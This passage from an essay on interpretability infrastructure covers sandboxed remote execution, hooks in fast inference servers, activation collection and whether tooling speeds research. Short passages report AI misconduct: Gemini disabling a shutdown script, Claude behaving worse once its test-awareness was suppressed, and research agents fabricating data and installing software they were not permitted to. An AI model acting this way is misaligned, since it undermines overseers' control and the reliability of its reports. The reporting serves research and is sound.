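It is less clear how NDIF now isolates its users. The remote execution part of its January 2026 documentation has a section called "Python Module Whitelist", which suggests that users' code can import only approved modules. A whitelist alone is fairly weak protection, because Python code can often reach a forbidden function through an object it is allowed to use. NDIF may well have other safeguards, but the paper's objection to Garçon now applies partly to nnsight too, because sharing a model safely depends on how well the server confines the code it receives.

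### Why fast servers complicate hooks

For researchers with their own GPUs, another problem is speed. nnsight and TransformerLens normally run Hugging Face's model code, which is easy to modify but slow. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to serve large models to many users, can be around ten times faster. They save time by rearranging the computation, so a simple hook no longer receives the data it was written to read.

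A server may merge requests that arrive at about the same time into one batch. If three prompts have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the server joins them into a single list of 12 tokens, with the second prompt in rows 5 to 7, counting from 0. A hook that takes the last row, as `keep_last` did in Garçon, would get only the end of the third prompt. A hook that silences neuron 7 in every row would alter all three users' results. The hook therefore needs the prompt boundaries, here 0, 5, 8 and 12, and a record of which user sent each prompt.

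Servers also split long prompts. If the limit is 4,096 tokens per pass, a 10,000-token prompt takes three passes, and token 9,000 is at position 808 of the third. Software that saves activations has to track these positions and put the pieces back together.

Sharding adds a third difficulty, because each GPU may hold only part of an activation. nnsight's version for vLLM collects the parts, runs the researcher's code on the complete tensor on every GPU, and splits the result again. This lets researchers work with almost any activation, but the GPUs have to exchange more data. A simpler solution is to read only the residual stream, just after the GPUs have combined their results, when each has a full copy.

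Finally, servers often record a sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it, to avoid the delay of issuing each command from Python. These recordings, which Nvidia calls CUDA graphs, make it hard to use a hook that acts only on certain requests.

### Reading a trillion-parameter model overnight

Goodfire dealt with these problems by modifying SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. It wanted to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Goodfire estimated that a model of this size required activations for billions of tokens, and chose 3 billion for a first attempt. Training uses the activations themselves, so Garçon's method of keeping short summaries on the server wouldn't have been enough. The compressed data for just one layer took up about 33 TB.

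The task allowed some shortcuts. Goodfire already had the text it needed, so the model didn't have to generate any. A transformer can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. Goodfire could also do without CUDA graphs, which mainly help with generation. It read the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs in each machine had already combined their results.

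The remaining problem was moving the data without delaying the model. During the forward pass, Goodfire's code makes only a quick copy of the activations within GPU memory. A separate thread moves this copy to the computer's main memory, and another splits up the merged prompts, labels each token's activations and writes them to disk.

With this system, a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. At that rate, ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken 347 days.

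Goodfire then trained the autoencoder and used its features to steer the model, changing the model's written reasoning as it worked on coding problems. Goodfire's post gives examples of this steering but does not measure how well the features explain the model. The best-supported result in the post is the speed, which Goodfire achieved with 80 GPUs and a pipeline built for one kind of job.

### vLLM-Lens

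In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released vLLM-Lens, a more general tool. It is a free plugin for vLLM, developed by Alan Cooney, the co-author of CircuitsVis. Researchers can use it to save residual-stream activations, apply trained probes to them or steer the model by adding a vector to the residual stream. It also supports activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. vLLM-Lens tracks which rows belong to which request, so one batch can contain a steered prompt, a prompt whose activations a researcher is saving and an ordinary prompt.

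The developers timed vLLM-Lens on 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, using a single GPU and saving one layer's residual stream for every token. It was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM when vLLM saved no activations.

The developers ran every test on the Isambard cluster, where they had also tuned vLLM-Lens, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured it. They mostly used the other libraries' default settings and did not test nnsight's remote service. The nnsight result is also weak evidence about the limits of its design. nnsight was slower than Hugging Face's library even though it ran on vLLM, which points to an inefficiency in the version tested. In a provisional test, a pending update to nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times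 slower on four.

The results on larger models matter more for researchers who need several machines. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples from a dataset in which models play a role. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, finished in 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 GPUs spread over four machines. Gemma 3 27B took 1 minute 58 seconds on two GPUs. The larger model used about 18 times as much GPU time but took little more than twice as long to finish. The developers have no comparable figure for nnsight because it ran out of memory in their multi-machine tests.

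vLLM-Lens gains this speed by doing less than Garçon or nnsight. It works only with the residual stream, so a researcher can't use it to silence a neuron in layer 10 without first extending it. The developers said in April that they were working on a Garçon-style interface. It had not appeared in version 1.1.0 of vLLM-Lens, available in May 2026, which still required researchers to edit the plugin's source code to add a new kind of hook, a job its developers thought a coding agent could do fairly easily.

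## Does better infrastructure speed up interpretability research?

The developers of Garçon, TransformerLens and nnsight all expected their tools to save researchers time. From there it is a short step to a bigger claim, that investment in such tools speeds up interpretability research as a whole. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interpretability is exploratory, so it takes many small experiments. Elhage and colleagues describe their work as "poking at" models, and Nanda points out that researchers often begin a project without knowing which questions to ask.
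2. Each experiment on a large model has a fixed cost in loading, sharding and code. Elhage and colleagues built Garçon to deal with this cost, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built nnsight and NDIF for much the same reason.
3. A shared tool cuts the cost for everyone who uses it. The developers of all three tools hold this view.
4. Researchers who run more experiments therefore understand more. Nanda comes closest to saying so.

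In 2025, Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers, described research as choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. He advised researchers to keep asking during exploration whether they were learning enough for the time they spent, and he called fast feedback and flexible tools "absolutely crucial" at that stage.

Elhage and colleagues claimed less for Garçon, reporting only the benefit of a single interface and a shorter "time to first plot." They borrowed the latter measure from users of Julia, a programming language that compiles code when it first runs, so the first graph of a session was notoriously slow to appear. In their view, deep learning researchers tend to overlook such delays because training a model takes so long anyway.

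Time to first plot is a good measure of how easily a researcher can start work, but it leaves out the time spent understanding the plot, planning the next experiment and discovering that a bug caused the result. Elhage and colleagues did not compare their team's research output before and after Garçon, so their post supports the claim that Garçon reduces waiting but not the claim that it speeds up research.

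### How much time can a tool save?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment takes 60 minutes, including 20 minutes to load the model. If a shared server cuts the loading time to 1 minute, the experiment takes 41 minutes, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Further work on loading could save at most 1 more minute, because the other 40 minutes are spent on other work.

The gain depends on how often researchers reload the model and how long the rest of the work takes:

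| Invented case | Minutes per experiment before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model for every experiment | 60 | 41 | 1.46 |
| Load once for every five experiments | 44 | 40.2 | 1.09 |
| Load every time, then work for three hours | 200 | 181 | 1.10 |

The second case is common with small models, since a notebook keeps a model in memory until the researcher closes it. The third resembles circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits the method found, even for prompts of only tens of words. Loading the model faster would not reduce that time.

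A tool that provides a modest speedup can still be worth building if enough people share it. Suppose the server in the first case took 160 hours to build, and ten researchers each run five experiments a week. Each experiment saves 19 minutes, so together they save almost 16 hours a week and recover the build time in about ten weeks. If the server needs four hours of maintenance a week, that becomes 13 or 14 weeks. A researcher who built it for personal use would need almost two years to recover the build time, even without maintenance.

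In these calculations, a minute of waiting counts as a minute lost. The saving is smaller if a researcher does something useful while a model loads. But a 20-minute wait can break someone's concentration, or discourage them from trying an idea that will probably fail.

Some experiments don't happen at all without the right tool, and a speedup ratio doesn't measure this. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scale and efficiency enable whole classes of experiments. Goodfire's overnight collection of activations from a trillion-parameter model is a clear example. Making such experiments possible is a stronger reason to build infrastructure than saving 19 minutes, but it applies only to research that needs such a large model or so much data.

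### When quick code becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders shows how infrastructure can limit research. In 2024 the team moved from its one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Strad's *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarizes a discussion in which team members described the engineering. The mathematics of the autoencoder carried over to larger models fairly easily, but the autoencoders no longer fit on one GPU, so the team had to work out how to split their parameters across several.

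Shuffling the training data also became a problem. Activations from the same document tend to be alike, so an autoencoder that receives them in order trains on long runs of similar examples. Shuffling a dataset that fits in memory takes one line of code, but Anthropic's datasets grew to petabytes, far more than any machine's memory. One standard solution is to deal the examples at random into piles on disk, each small enough to fit in memory, and then shuffle each pile. A petabyte of data would fill 1,000 one-terabyte piles, and the machines would have to read and write the whole dataset twice.

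Anthropic's existing method took up more and more of each experiment as the data grew, until the team decided to design a new one. Strad reports that the researchers considered judging which code is worth polishing an important skill. They throw much of their code away after one experiment, so polishing all of it would waste time, but they need to notice which parts they will keep using.

The right choice can change with scale. Suppose a quick shuffling program takes 8 hours to write and 10 hours to run, while a careful one takes 80 hours to write and 1 hour to run. If an hour of waiting counts the same as an hour of work, the careful program saves time overall after eight runs. If the dataset becomes ten times larger and both running times grow in proportion, it saves time from the first run. A team may therefore be right to start with the quick program and replace it later.

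The shuffling example is better evidence for the value of infrastructure than Garçon's time to first plot, because shuffling was delaying experiments the team already wanted to run. It also suggests waiting until a bottleneck appears before spending much time removing it.

### Do more experiments produce more understanding?

Nanda now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, whose experience suggests that speed is not enough. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations using only a few features at a time. It found designs that scored better and showed that it could apply the method to frontier models without problems. But it didn't know how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what researchers could do with a lower one.

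Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls this a significant tactical error that made progress much slower than it could have been. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. Better infrastructure would have helped the team improve its scores sooner, but the team still would not have known whether the scores mattered.

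The team learned more once it began using *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger goal. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary trained probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. The team concluded that the method was useful but that the field was putting too much effort into it.

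Nanda distinguishes between true results and useful ones. An experiment can prove that one autoencoder has lower error than another without helping anyone understand a model.

 

*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 review, calls for both conceptual and practical improvements to the field's methods, and for a better understanding of how to apply them to specific goals. Infrastructure mostly helps with the practical improvements.

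Investigations vary in how much tooling they need. Google DeepMind was able to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down without access to the model's activations. Methods that look inside the model would have taken a lot of work, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

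The other investigation did need access to a model's internals. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting this difference while the model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction. The method would take a few lines of code on a small model, but the researchers had to apply it to the large model whose behaviour was in doubt. Good infrastructure is especially valuable when an easy method has to be applied to a model that is hard to access.

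Nanda is also less confident in small models than he was when he released TransformerLens, which strengthens this case. His team now worries that findings from models such as GPT-2 Small may be quirks that don't carry over to frontier models, and it expects a more convincing justification for studying them. Google DeepMind also welcomes new infrastructure for work on proxy tasks, but only "once issues are identified".

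Some people doubt that research needs such definite targets. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Lindsey, too, finds objective tasks more useful for confirming a result than for guiding the research. One project he supervised began with a vague question: what is a chatbot's "Assistant" character? The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. Flexible tools matter a great deal in this style of research because nobody knows in advance which experiment will be important.

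Quicker experiments also let researchers check results sooner, which is the best reply to the worry that faster research merely produces more mistakes. Suppose a researcher tests 20 wrong ideas, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating the test on fresh data for every idea that passes takes only one extra experiment on average, and it lowers the chance that any wrong idea passes both tests to about 5%.

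The reply works only if researchers spend some of the time they save on checking. Somebody who uses that time to try 20 more ideas will collect more false results. Repeating an experiment also doesn't help when the measure is poor, as it was for Google DeepMind's autoencoders. Infrastructure therefore probably speeds up research most when a team already has a good way to recognize progress and is waiting for its experiments to run.

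### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, reduce the work of building a tool. If an agent cut the work on the hypothetical server from 160 hours to 16, a single researcher would make up the building time in about ten weeks instead of two years. More people could then reasonably build their own tools instead of sharing one.

Agents that run experiments also benefit from some of the same infrastructure as people. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that giving agents a live notebook was the most important improvement. An agent that works through scripts may spend several minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to start again. In a notebook, the model stays in memory while the agent corrects the faulty cell.

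Goodfire's agents made experiments so easy to run that checking them became the main bottleneck. Research has no equivalent of the software tests that show whether a program works. The agents also tended to be optimistic. Some generated artificial data when a bug stopped them from getting real results, and others accepted an obviously suspicious accuracy of 100%. Goodfire used other agents as critics, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire expected many of these faults to fade as models improved. Agents can also repeat one another's work, which makes replication easier, although agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

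Shared servers need better security when agents use them, because a lab can't trust agents as readily as Garçon's builders trusted their colleagues. Goodfire saw agents install software through the notebook server when they weren't allowed to install it the usual way.

Developers of shared libraries have responded by making their tools easier for agents to use. nnsight's November 2026 release includes add-ons for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a file that directs agents to the right documentation for each task. These additions matter because nnsight's design has changed a lot, and an agent may have learned an older version during training. Goodfire found that agents work best with the clear, well-documented software that human newcomers also need.

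TransformerLens has gone further by using agents for its own maintenance. Since Larson announced the plan to have Claude draft adapters, the project has added more than 20 architectures in a single batch of work credited jointly to Claude Fable 5. The library's tests compare each adapter's output with the original model's, and this work exposed subtle errors. For one family of models, part of the library applied the wrong method of encoding token positions, which changed some logits by as much as 13.6. Another bug left dropout, a source of randomness meant only for training, switched on during experiments with certain models. A researcher with a private tool might never have noticed either error, and fixing them in the shared library corrected them for every user.

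vLLM-Lens reports that agents struggled to reason about the internals of vLLM, whose plugin system has little documentation. They found it easier to add hooks to the vLLM-Lens plugin, probably because it already tracks which rows belong to which request.

These experiences suggest that agents will replace some shared tools but not others. A researcher can ask an agent for a one-off graphic and see at once whether it looks right. Code that reads activations from a sharded model is riskier, because a mistake can produce plausible numbers from the wrong place. Shared libraries will increasingly be worth maintaining because they provide code that many people have tested and that agents can build on.
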